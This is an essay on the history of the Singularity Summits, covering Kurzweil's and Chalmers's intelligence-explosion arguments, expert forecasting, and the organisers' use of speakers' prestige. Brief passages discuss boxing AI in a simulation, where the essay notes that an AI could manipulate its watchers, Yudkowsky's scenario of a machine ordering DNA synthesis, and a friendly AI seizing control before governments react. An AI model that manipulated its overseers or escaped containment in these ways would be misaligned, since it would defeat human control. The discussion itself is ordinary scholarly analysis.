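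Kurzweil's weakest reply was about software. In the book he argues that software also improves exponentially, citing the speech-recognition program Dragon. In 1985 it cost $5,000 and recognised 1,000 words. By 2000 it cost $50 and recognised 100,000. The number of words per dollar therefore rose ten-thousandfold in fifteen years, doubling every thirteen or fourteen months. This is impressive, but it measures only how many words a dollar buys. Dragon could write down the phrase "Chicks dig me" without understanding it any better than Watson did, and Kurzweil had no comparable curve for understanding.

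He also replied to people who wanted to give up dangerous technologies. He said this would deprive everyone of great benefits, require a totalitarian government to enforce it, and drive the work underground. The last two points are plausible for a technology that anyone can develop cheaply, but weaker where the work needs rare materials or very large machines, some of which ordinary governments already control.

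### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers is best known for his work on consciousness, and he too had been Hofstadter's doctoral student. He had been interested in the idea of an intelligence explosion since his student days. He called his 2009 talk "Simulation and the singularity". The reporter for The New Atlantis judged it "far and away the best talk of the day" but had doubts about its ethics. The invitation led Chalmers to write a long paper, which he published the following year in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

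Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls human-level AI simply "AI". "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something defeats the process.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something defeats the process.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something defeats the process.
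4. So there will be AI++ before too long, unless something defeats the process.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was much less committed to dates than Kurzweil. He thought software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

One of his reasons for the first premise was that the brain is a machine that we will eventually be able to copy closely enough for the copy to behave as intelligently as the original. Another was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it too. A barrier that evolution got past can probably be overcome again. Neither reason shows which method will work, and both are compatible with most of what Mitchell and Bray said.

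The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since, as he joked, better sex doesn't make for cleverer babies. An exact copy of a brain has a similar problem, because you could make one without understanding why it works. Running the copy faster would not necessarily make it think more deeply. If the first AI came from a learning program, there would be more obvious things to improve.

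The third premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Chalmers assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation builds one that is 10% more intelligent. After *n* generations the total gain is a factor of 1.1^*n*, which passes 100 at the forty-ninth generation. But suppose the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The total is then

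1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

and the process never gets more than about 21% beyond where it started, however many generations you allow. Chalmers recognised diminishing returns of this kind as a possible obstacle. His argument doesn't rule them out, so the third premise is the one I would press hardest.

A simpler objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise by 10%. Chalmers replied that it is enough if some ability helps a system create successors with more of that ability, and if other abilities we care about rise along with it. This is a good reply, but it adds another way for the process to fail, because machines might become better at designing machines without improving much at anything else.

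Disasters, shortages or a decision to stop could also defeat the process. If everyone adopted McKibben's view and acted on it, there would be no AI++, but Chalmers's argument would still be sound. The "unless" in his conclusion makes it easier to defend than Kurzweil's, but much harder to test.

To reduce the danger, Chalmers suggested developing AI inside a simulated world and studying it before letting it affect ours. He acknowledged that researchers would learn nothing if no information could leave the simulation, but that if they could watch the AI, what they saw might influence them, and a very intelligent AI could exploit that.

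Chalmers also discussed uploading, and his view differed from the one Koch later took. He considered a person whose brain cells are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour would not change, so if their experience faded along the way, they would at some point insist that they saw bright red when they saw only a dull pink. Chalmers found this implausible and concluded that the experience would probably remain. He was less sure that the uploaded person would be the same person as the original.

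Kurzweil replied to Chalmers at the 2009 Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) says he mostly disagreed with Chalmers about how to pursue the singularity and thought some of his questions unimportant, but defended philosophy because our moral system depends on it. The magazine's blogger asked whether copying a brain at a very low level would make its higher-level structure easier to understand. This is a problem for Kurzweil's plan, which requires scientists to learn how the brain works, and it means a copied brain might not help with Chalmers's second premise.

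The paper drew 26 responses in the same journal. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher who had also spoken in 2009, distinguished an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence. If a society of simulated minds ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see very rapid change, but the minds might notice nothing unusual. The economist Robin Hanson compared conflict between people and their AI successors to the familiar conflict between generations. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, described how one might confine an AI more securely than Chalmers had proposed.

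Shanahan (2012), a specialist in AI at Imperial College London, asked how far people could understand AI+. He began with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. He suggested that a mind designed by machines might be stranger to us than a lion, and might even lack our habit of dividing the world into a self and everything else. In *The singularity*, his reply to the commentators, Chalmers (2012) kept to his main claim that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions defeat the process.

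## What did Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker say in 2012?

Kahneman told the last Summit that he doubted anyone could predict the distant future, and that people are too ready to believe a coherent story about it. Pinker talked about the decline of violence. He had rejected the idea of a coming singularity in a magazine four years earlier. Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit San Francisco, Oct 13/14* (2012) listed both psychologists among the main speakers for the meeting, at the Nob Hill Masonic Center.

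### Kahneman's conversation

Kahneman had won the Nobel prize in economics for research on how people make judgements and decisions, much of which he did with his late colleague Amos Tversky. He opened the second day by answering a moderator's questions over Skype from New York rather than giving a lecture. Most of *Q&A* (Kahneman, 2012) covers the ideas in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and only the last few questions are about the singularity.

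The book divides thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2", which people tend to use as little as they can. Kahneman gave the example of a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. He said that about half of the students at Princeton, Harvard and MIT get this wrong because they don't stop to check. He answered "Not at all" when the moderator asked whether studying such mistakes had made him a better thinker.

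Experts make the same kinds of mistake, and Kahneman said they find it very hard to know where their expertise ends. He suggested asking whether a subject allows expertise, and whether the expert has had a decent chance to learn from feedback. A weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts a year and finds out the next day whether it rained, while somebody who predicts in 2012 that the singularity will come in 2045 has to wait 33 years to check a single forecast.

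Kahneman said he had "grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind", and added that he knew this was an issue for his audience. The same doubts apply to sceptics such as Hofstadter, who doubted in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. He had no more feedback on forecasts of that length than Kurzweil did.

Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman once told flight instructors in the Israeli air force that praise teaches better than punishment. One of them objected that cadets usually did worse after he praised them and better after he screamed at them. But an unusually good flight is partly luck, so the next one will probably be worse whatever the instructor says, and an unusually bad flight will probably be followed by a better one. The instructor had seen plenty of results and drawn the wrong lesson from them. A forecaster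 can do the same after one success. (Brooks's formula for the iPod was exactly right in the month he presented it.)

Kahneman thought optimism was the most significant bias, though he had not studied it himself. In his view, optimists are more likely to become influential, and they tend to think they have more control than they do. He advised organisations to make dissent legitimate and to protect their pessimists, "although nobody likes to hear them". If he was right, the best-known technology forecasts will tend to come from people who are more optimistic than most of their colleagues.

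The moderator also brought up the "outside view", which means forecasting a case from how similar ones turned out rather than from its own details. Kahneman said people would never do this naturally but could learn to, as a doctor can check an intuition about a patient against statistics. It isn't clear which cases are similar to the singularity. Kurzweil would choose computing trends that continued for decades, and Pinker chose inventions that never arrived. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, rather than disagreements about the technology itself. If so, the outside view can't settle the matter, because people disagree about which part of history to look at.

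When the moderator quoted Amara's saying about short-term and long-term predictions, which Brooks had used in 2007, Kahneman agreed that people are built for the short term. But he thought long-term prediction depended mainly on whether the world is predictable. If it is unpredictable in principle, nobody will predict it well, "no matter how clever we are". His doubt goes further than that of Vinge, who thought nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds but was willing to say roughly when they would arrive.

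### Believing in scenarios

The moderator then asked for a checklist of biases to watch for when thinking about the singularity. Kahneman named one, "believing in scenarios". People judge a story about the future by how well it hangs together and by whether they can think of an alternative. In his view, such stories almost always turn out wrong because something happens that nobody expected. He said the singularity was a particularly appealing scenario because it looked inevitable, but that "inevitable things don't always happen".

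In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the average estimates were 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

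The same mistake is easy to make with a longer story. Kurzweil's argument has five steps. Suppose each of them is 80% likely and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all five happen is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Each step looks fairly safe, but the whole story will probably fail.

This is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because his steps are not independent. If computing power keeps getting cheaper, a cheap computer will almost certainly match a brain's processing power at some point. The calculation should therefore use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If the first step is 80% likely and each of the other four is 95% likely given the steps before it, the total is 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 65%.

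The calculation also covers only one story, and there may be several ways to reach the same result. In the 2008 special report, Vinge listed five. People might build a superhuman AI, connect their own minds closely to computers, or improve their brains biologically. Humanity and its networks might together amount to a superhuman being, or a vast network of tiny embedded processors might. Take just three such routes, each with a 33% chance, and suppose that they are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

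1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70

You can therefore expect the singularity even if you think each detailed scenario for it is probably wrong. Kahneman's warning is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's particular account, but a much weaker reason to doubt that superhuman intelligence will arrive in some form.

The 70% figure depends on the routes failing for different reasons. If every route needs the same scientific breakthrough, and that breakthrough has a 30% chance of happening, the total chance can't be more than 30%, no matter how many routes there are. Vinge's routes differ quite a lot, since improving human brains would not require anyone to program an AI, but a large enough war could stop all of them.

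The last question was whether AI might help people correct their biases. Kahneman answered with a story about a logician who had taught him. Somebody asked the logician when a computer would understand language, and he replied, "Never. And by 'never' I mean at least 20 years."

Kahneman was a student in the early 1950s, so "at least 20 years" was correct. "Never" has done much worse. People now hold long conversations with language models, although Mitchell and others dispute how much the models understand. If the logician was serious, he had good reason to think the achievement was a long way off, but treated that as a reason to think it would never happen. Confident sceptics of the singularity can make the same mistake. Kahneman drew no conclusion in favour of either side, saying only that our ability to predict what is possible is "extraordinarily limited". (In 2019, in a comment that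 Edge's *Special Events* (2019) printed, he was puzzled by how often people still said what AI "cannot do".)

### How the hosts already used his research

The institute's researchers knew this work well. MIRI lists a 2009 talk by Yudkowsky called "Cognitive biases and giant risks". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also drew on the work in their paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Muehlhauser asked readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’*, and he had linked to a preprint by the end of March 2012, more than six months before Kahneman spoke.

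Muehlhauser and Salamon begin by declining to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story made of many probable steps can be improbable as a whole. They cite Tversky and Kahneman for this. They also cite Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and a firm critic of the singularity. Nordmann (2008) complained in *Singular Simplicity* that the idea is so bold that people stop asking whether it is credible. The essay's subtitle calls the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong".

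The two researchers also don't assume that Moore's law will continue, that better hardware determines progress in software, or that a faster computer thinks faster. This protects them from most of what the Summit's sceptics had said against Kurzweil. They defend three broader claims:

- There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
- If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
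- The result could be disastrous or enormously good, depending on whether the explosion is controlled, as Salamon had argued in 2009.

These claims also form a chain, so their probabilities multiply. But many different events could make each one true, so each is more likely than any single story that would fulfil it. The disadvantage is that nobody can show the first claim to be false before 2100. Unlike these claims, Yudkowsky's 2007 account of a machine that emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory is a detailed story. It usefully illustrates what a superhuman mind might do, but it is very unlikely to come true in every detail.

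### Armstrong's study of AI predictions

Later on the day of Kahneman's conversation, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described what he and a colleague, Kaj Sotala, had found in the Singularity Institute's collection of AI predictions, which went back to the 1950s. Armstrong (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, opened with some failed forecasts and later discussed the psychologist James Shanteau's work on when experts perform well. The most important condition is feedback. It also helps if the experts agree with one another and can break the problem into parts. People who predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks, have no completed example to learn from, and most don't break the problem down.

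Armstrong distinguished "grind" from "insight". You can predict roughly when a film studio will finish its next blockbuster, because enough people working for long enough will produce one, and earlier films show how long that takes. You can't use the same method to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because a proof requires a new idea. Armstrong complained that many forecasters treat AGI as grind by predicting when the hardware will be ready and leaving out the insight.

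His data were 95 predictions of when AGI would arrive. He reduced each one to a single middle estimate, and admitted this was somewhat subjective. The dates were "all over the place". Two typical predictions could easily be 20 years apart, and about seven were later than 2100. Experts showed no sign of converging on a date.

About a third of the predictions put AGI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong mentioned the folk explanation that such a date is close enough to make the work worth doing but too far away for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong soon. The clustering is noticeable but not overwhelming, since an even spread over the next 50 years would put a fifth of the dates in any ten-year range.

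Armstrong found no real evidence for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before they expect to die. Hofstadter suspected that fear of death had clouded Kurzweil's judgement, and Zorpette made a similar accusation in the 2008 special report. According to a biology blogger's summary, Zorpette complained that believers predicted their advances within a period "conveniently short" enough for them to hope to live for ever. Hofstadter and Zorpette may have been right about Kurzweil, but Armstrong's data don't suggest that most people choose their dates this way.

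Armstrong's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and also like old predictions that had already failed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reported that the comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The error does not affect the more general reason for distrusting the experts, which is their lack of feedback.

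The collection also left out people who thought the date was unknowable and so never published a forecast. When a questioner asked whether Armstrong had compared AI with other problems that people eventually solved, he said he would like to but had no convenient data. His figures therefore show that AI forecasts disagreed widely, but not whether they were worse than forecasts about other difficult inventions.

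Armstrong most trusted the forecasts about copying human brains in software. His colleague Anders Sandberg had broken that task into parts, most of which needed only sustained work, and had run simulations under three sets of assumptions. The likely dates still covered the whole century, so Armstrong concluded that other forecasts should be at least as uncertain. Breaking a task down makes a forecast more careful, but it doesn't show whether some other method will succeed first.

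Armstrong's own 80% estimate for AGI was "something like 5 to 100 years", or 2017 to 2112. When someone asked whether more uncertainty meant that AGI would come later than people thought, he said it could also come sooner, because the crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. He was more confident that many AGI designs could behave dangerously in unexpected ways. The people building such a system should therefore be able to convince moderate sceptics that it is safe. The claim about danger also comes from experts without feedback, but it is modest, and a builder needs a much stronger claim to conclude that no precautions are necessary.

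### Pinker on violence

Pinker called his Summit talk "A History of Violence", the title of a lecture he had given the year before for Edge, a website on science and ideas. In that lecture, he said that violence had declined over long stretches of time and that we may be living in the most peaceful period our species has known (Pinker, 2011). Long Now (2012) filmed him presenting the same case on 8 October, days before the Summit.

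Renee Blodgett, a blogger who attended the Summit, describes a talk along these lines. Pinker compared violence before and after the rise of states, and she took from the talk that literacy reduces violence by helping reason overcome superstition. In her short account, she mentions no argument about the singularity. She seems to have found violence a surprising topic for people interested in the future of technology.

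In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, his 2011 book on the subject, Pinker estimates that about 15% of people in a sample of prehistoric societies died violently. For the twentieth century he gives about 3%, even counting genocides and famines that governments caused. Homicide rates in Europe fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. The homicide figures are fairly solid, but the prehistoric ones are weaker because archaeologists have excavated only some sites, and those with many violent deaths may have attracted more attention.

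This case for long-run progress probably suited the audience, but it did not depend on computers or acceleration, and Pinker did not claim that the decline in violence would necessarily continue. It is hard to tell whether the risk of the largest wars has fallen at all. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last at least another century before statisticians could rule out chance. Very large, rare events give experts little of the feedback that Kahneman thought they needed.

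### Pinker's 2008 statement

Pinker argued against the singularity in IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report, which included short statements by ten scientists and technologists. "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity," he wrote. Most of the others were also doubtful, and the biology blogger counted only three who expected it within 70 years. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic but said he didn't know why he felt that way.

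Pinker gave two reasons. One was that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely or even possible. When he was a child, futurists promised domed cities, underwater cities, commuting by jet-pack, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, and none of these arrived. His point is correct, and close to Kahneman's about scenarios, but he listed only failures. Futurists also imagined video calls and machines that beat people at chess, which did arrive. Most of his examples also failed partly because few people wanted them enough to pay for them. Companies have strong reasons to want machines that can do any kind of paid work, so the failure of domed cities is weak evidence about AI.

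His other reason was that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. This is a good objection to anyone who predicts AGI from Moore's law alone, and Armstrong later raised it too. But processing power mattered more than the phrase suggests, since neural networks needed a great deal of it to succeed.

A believer could accept both of Pinker's reasons and still have an argument. Chalmers's case, for example, doesn't start from a vivid picture of the future or from the speed of computers. Pinker's statement does not deal with it, and he would find it hard to reject Chalmers's premise that the brain is a machine, since in *How the Mind Works* he argues that the mind is a kind of computation. (He later criticised stories about AI takeovers for giving machines "a parochial alpha-male psychology", in a remark that the introduction to Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated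 Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes, but that is an objection to what the machines would want.)

Pinker's statement was only a few sentences long. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and then a company that modelled AI on the human brain, also gave a short statement, but he attacked the argument more directly. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly. But he said there would be no runaway growth, because exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially and always reaches a limit. This is a valid objection to an endless intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's version already allowed for physical limits, though, so Hawkins also needed a reason to think that they lie close to the human level.

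## How did the organisers choose these speakers and use their names?

The organisers invited prominent people from a widening range of fields. About half of the speakers at the seven Summits already promoted superhuman AI or something similar, and only about one in fifteen gave the audience a reason to doubt it. The publicity often named the critics without mentioning what they had argued, which gave a different impression.

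### Counting the speakers

MIRI lists the talks for each year. The table below sorts the speakers into three groups:

- Advocates worked for the institute or a close ally, or were already promoting superhuman AI, mind uploading or an end to ageing before they spoke. This group includes people who were trying to build human-level AI.
- Critics were outsiders who, according to published accounts, gave the audience a reason to doubt that the singularity is likely, near, predictable or desirable.
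- Other outsiders were everyone else, and most of them spoke on their own subject.

The table counts each person once for every year they spoke. It leaves out unnamed panellists and anyone who only introduced, interviewed or moderated.

| Year | Advocates | Critics | Other outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 7 | 2 (Hofstadter, McKibben) | 2 | 11 |
| 2007 | 12 | 2 (Norvig, Brooks) | 5 | 19 |
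| 2008 | 8 | 1 (Horgan) | 6 | 15 |
| 2009 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 26 |
| 2010 | 10 | 1 (Bray) | 9 | 20 |
| 2011 | 10 | 1 (Cowen) | 14 | 25 |
| 2012 | 7 | 2 (Kahneman, Mitchell) | 8 | 17 |
| All years | 67 | 9 | 57 | 133 |

These are appearances rather than people, since Kurzweil alone accounts for seven of them.

Most of the outsiders didn't come to challenge the singularity, although they are usually described that way. Sebastian Thrun talked about driverless cars in 2006. In 2010 the magician James Randi asked whether there is such a thing as scientific consensus, and Irene Pepperberg, known for teaching a parrot to use words, spoke about animal intelligence. In 2012 Temple Grandin, who is autistic and designs livestock facilities, explained how people think differently, and the science writer Carl Zimmer talked about viruses.

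Some of the other outsiders were on the advocates' side, including Chalmers and Terry Sejnowski, the neuroscientist who was hopeful about reverse-engineering brains. The table doesn't count either man as an advocate because neither had campaigned for the idea, but the eminent scientists on the programme were not all there to object.

Several of the choices are doubtful. You could remove Brooks from the critics, because he said "when", not "if", and Bray, because his talk was about cells and he is not reported to have drawn a conclusion about the singularity. That would leave seven. You could also add six people:

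- Cory Doctorow, who called his 2006 talk "Singularity or Dark Age?"
- Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, whose 2007 title promised "comedic complexity" on the road to the singularity
- Zorpette, who had mocked singularity enthusiasts in print but seems to have moderated Horgan's debate
- Stuart Hameroff, who thinks consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, a view Kurzweil rejected at the end of the first day in 2009
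- David Brin, a novelist, who asked in 2011 why making gods "would … bother anybody"
- Pinker, who had dismissed the singularity elsewhere but apparently not on stage

Including all six would make 15 critics out of 134, or about one in nine. The line between advocates and other outsiders is even less clear. Marcus Hutter, for example, counts as an advocate because he worked on the theory of general AI, although he was also an ordinary university researcher. But moving a dozen names either way would still leave advocates with 40% to 60% of the appearances.

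The other outsiders rose from about a fifth of the speakers in 2006 to about half from 2009 onwards, but no year had more than two critics. As the Summit grew, the organisers broadened it mainly by adding people who talked about other subjects.

### From "a range of thinkers" to a list of names

Disagreement was part of the early publicity. In the April 2006 press release that Yudkowsky posted, Todd Davies, associate director of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, spoke for the university host rather than the institute. He said that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable, and he promised "a range of thinkers".

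The same release listed a question for each of nine speakers to address. Only Hofstadter's was about how likely machines were to overtake people. Kurzweil's was about whether the singularity would be gradual or rapid, and Yudkowsky's was about how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. McKibben had no question and was listed last, perhaps because he was appearing by video link.

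Stanford's name made the event look more academic than its backers were. The sponsors were the institute, Kurzweil's website, Thiel's fund, a design studio, a drug company and the Stanford Transhumanist Association, a student club that two freshmen started in 2004 to spread awareness of technologies for extending human abilities.

By 2009 the organisers were promoting the speakers' eminence. The Singularity Institute (2009) announced talks by "the world's most eminent experts" on subjects from venture capital to life extension, and quoted Kurzweil calling the Summit the "premier conference on the Singularity". A copy of the release in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) also includes a promise that the event would bring together "a visionary community". That description was fair, since no critic spoke that year.

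The organisers' use of names is clearest in the lists of past speakers. In July 2012, The Kurzweil Library announced the coming Summit with six of them: Hofstadter, Norvig, Thrun, Brooks, Justin Rattner of Intel, and Stephen Wolfram, who created the Mathematica software. In the table, three of the six are critics and none is an advocate, although critics had made only about 6% of the appearances up to then. But the critics were not included for their criticism. The announcement gives the six people's jobs and achievements but not their opinions, and it leaves out McKibben and Horgan, who were writers.

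Hofstadter was not a supporter, although a reader could easily assume that everyone named here was. He and Norvig did take the subject seriously, though, and listing people as past conference speakers is not a claim that they agree with the hosts. MIRI's own, longer list is more balanced, with the same three critics among fifteen names that also include Kurzweil, Thiel and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute.

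The Kurzweil Library also called the Summit "the first academic symposium" on the technological singularity. Hofstadter's Stanford symposium took place in 2000, so the claim is defensible only if "first" means the first to use the word "singularity". "Academic" is also too strong a word for an event held at a university only once.

Other outlets repeated similar descriptions. In January 2012 the technology blog 33rd Square used nearly the same words, named the same six past speakers, and credited the institute's blog. Its biography of Pinker covers his professorship, prizes and books but not his opinion of the singularity. It also listed Cowen and Thiel as confirmed speakers, though neither appears in MIRI's list of talks for that year. io9's *Vernor Vinge and Temple Grandin to speak at Singularity Summit 2012* (2012) called the Summit "one of the leading academic forums" on the subject.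 Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) had already quoted an account of the opening reception that called the Summit the world's leading forum for "serious discussion of incredible things to come".

Some readers did not accept the implied endorsement. Boing Boing advertised the 2012 meeting by listing Kahneman, Pinker and Grandin among "the most brilliant minds in the world". One reader commented that such minds would know the singularity was "bunk". Another replied that these were smart people and that most of them weren't "singularity" people, which agrees with the table.

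### What the organisers said they wanted

The Singularity Institute stated its aims most fully in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), which opens with a letter by Vassar. According to the plan, the Summit "spreads our core message, raises funds", and sometimes brings top researchers to work on problems related to AI. The institute wanted corporate sponsors for the Summit and considered holding it in other countries, such as Australia, if it could do so profitably. It described the event to its supporters as a "TED-style conference", after the popular series of short talks, rather than an academic symposium.

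The institute also wrote that the Summit now had "a track record of prestigious speakers", and that this made it easier to recruit popular speakers and keep the event going. Its five examples were Kurzweil, Norvig, Hofstadter, Wolfram and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. Norvig and Hofstadter had given critical talks, so the institute plainly thought a critic's name could help it attract other people. It did not list hearing objections among the Summit's purposes.

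It also pointed out that some speakers had gone on to do important work on its central questions, and named Chalmers, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the economist James Miller. This suggests that it cared about more than reputation and money. Inviting outsiders to think about a problem is a sensible first step towards getting them to research it.

In February 2011 staff members told Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the Summit made a slight profit. Karnofsky (2011) recorded the institute's total expenses as about $500,000 a year, and its income over the past year as $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel. A commenter on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the online announcement of the plan, asked why the institute was handing its rationality training to another organisation but keeping the Summit. The likely reason,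 already stated in the plan, was that the Summit was "beginning to yield a profit" while reaching more people. The institute sold the Summit sixteen months later.

Vassar was responsible for organising the 2009 Summit, according to Cobb (2009), who interviewed him and another organiser, Michael Anissimov, on a podcast. In 2012 Anissimov told io9 that they had made "an extra effort" to find speakers from many backgrounds and disciplines, so that the event would cover the most exciting areas of technology and philosophy while still concentrating on AI, biotechnology and the longer-term future. He did not mention seeking a variety of opinions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute and spoke at two Summits, gave Karnofsky a similar reason for valuing the event, calling it a place for "discussing and disseminating these ideas" (GiveWell, 2011).

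The organisers said they wanted to spread their message, raise money, recruit researchers and cover many subjects. They did not say they invited critics to borrow the critics' prestige or to test their own beliefs. Both motives are inferences from the organisers' behaviour.

The speakers said even less about why they came. Modha (2008), in *Singularity Summit 2008*, wrote that the highlight of his day was the opening conversation with Vinge, and he listed several other speakers with their titles. That fits the institute's belief that eminent speakers attract others, but it doesn't explain why he accepted. Hofstadter came closer to giving a reason when he said that somebody needed to separate the good ideas from the rubbish. A speaker who thinks this has a motive to accept even if the hosts will benefit from his name.

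### Who was missing

In May 2006 Hibbard complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulation. He thought James Hughes was the obvious choice, and found it "puzzling" that Hughes wasn't on the programme. He also suggested the Dalai Lama, who had recently addressed a meeting of neuroscientists, as an ethical rather than a religious leader. Hibbard asked the organisers only to include his view, not to adopt it, and warned that excluding it would weaken the Summit. When someone suggested that he submit questions instead, he sent two messages.

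Hughes did speak the following year. The organisers may have taken Hibbard's advice, or they may have wanted Hughes anyway.

The complaint matters because it was about opposition to the institute itself. Most of the critics attacked Kurzweil's dates and curves, which the institute did not need, so it was much easier for the institute to be generous to them. A speaker who favoured regulation would have been more awkward. Hibbard believed that Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation, and that the institute hoped to build a friendly AI that would take over the world before governments could react.

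Robin Hanson is a partial exception. The table counts him as an advocate because he expected people to build intelligent machines, but he had debated Yudkowsky at length online and was one of his best-known opponents on the hard takeoff. The organisers invited him in 2009 and 2012. But MIRI lists his subjects as how society identifies experts and what a society of uploaded minds would be like, so he does not seem to have come to reopen the argument about takeoff.

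### Open inquiry or borrowed prestige?

The case that the organisers wanted open inquiry rests mostly on what happened on stage. They set up debates with Horgan and Cowen, and they put recordings of most of the critics' talks online. Their choice of McKibben is the best example, because he wanted people to refuse the technologies that the hosts hoped to develop safely, and he had no scientific standing to give the event. If the organisers had wanted only prestige, a friendly professor would have been a better choice.

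The organisers did find many friendly or neutral professors, though, and more as the years went by. Even when there were critics, the event remained Kurzweil's in some ways. The New Atlantis reported that the host in 2009 introduced him as the reason everyone was there. He then closed the first day by replying to the other speakers, and ran twenty minutes over, which nobody else had done. The live-blogger, who was hostile throughout, compared him to a king coming down after a play to give his judgement. The arrangement gave the most famous advocate the last word, although it is useful for speakers at a conference to answer one another.

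*Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), the Forbes report on that year's Summit, also shows how little opposition there was. It describes wild applause for Kurzweil and calls a talk on robot cars a crowd favourite. For a sceptic, Myers quoted Ariel Rabkin, a computer science student at Berkeley who had not attended. Rabkin said that human-level AI was "really hard" and that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity. The audience at the first Summit seems to have applauded doubters more warmly.

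Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The organisers let opponents speak and published what they said. They also wanted the fame of some of those opponents for its own sake, according to the strategic plan. The programmes from 2006 to 2008 are better evidence of open inquiry than the later ones. The lists of past speakers are hardly evidence of it at all, because they include the opponents' names without mentioning their disagreement.

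### Did the prestige work?

Using the speakers' names worked on some journalists and, the institute believed, on other speakers, but not on Karnofsky. He was deciding whether to recommend the institute to donors, so he had a reason to ask what the speakers actually believed.

In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off. He doubted that the institute was a good place to give money, but he planned to attend that year's Summit and said he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

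Karnofsky was still doubtful after the Summit. In the February 2011 interview, he told the staff that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with them, for instance by speaking at the Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed their mission or their ability to carry it out. In reply, they named Thiel and Tallinn. They said Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had not found one. Karnofsky thought a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind.

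In May 2012 he published a much longer critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Most of it concerned the institute's arguments about Friendly AI, but it also returned to the lack of endorsements. Supporters had offered him Thiel and Kurzweil as examples of endorsers. Karnofsky had watched both speak at Summits and had the impression that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, whereas the institute thought advanced AI would be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety depended on transparency and strong institutions rather than on a theory of friendliness. Karnofsky suspected that they might support the institute because of the Summit itself, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

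The Summit had therefore somewhat lowered his opinion of the institute, because he learned from the talks that even its most prominent supporters might not share its specific views. He also thought the institute gave lower priority to engaging with critics than with people naturally drawn to it. Although this seems harsh, given that the institute had put Hofstadter and Horgan on stage, hosting a yearly talk by a critic of Kurzweil is not the same as answering objections to its own plans.

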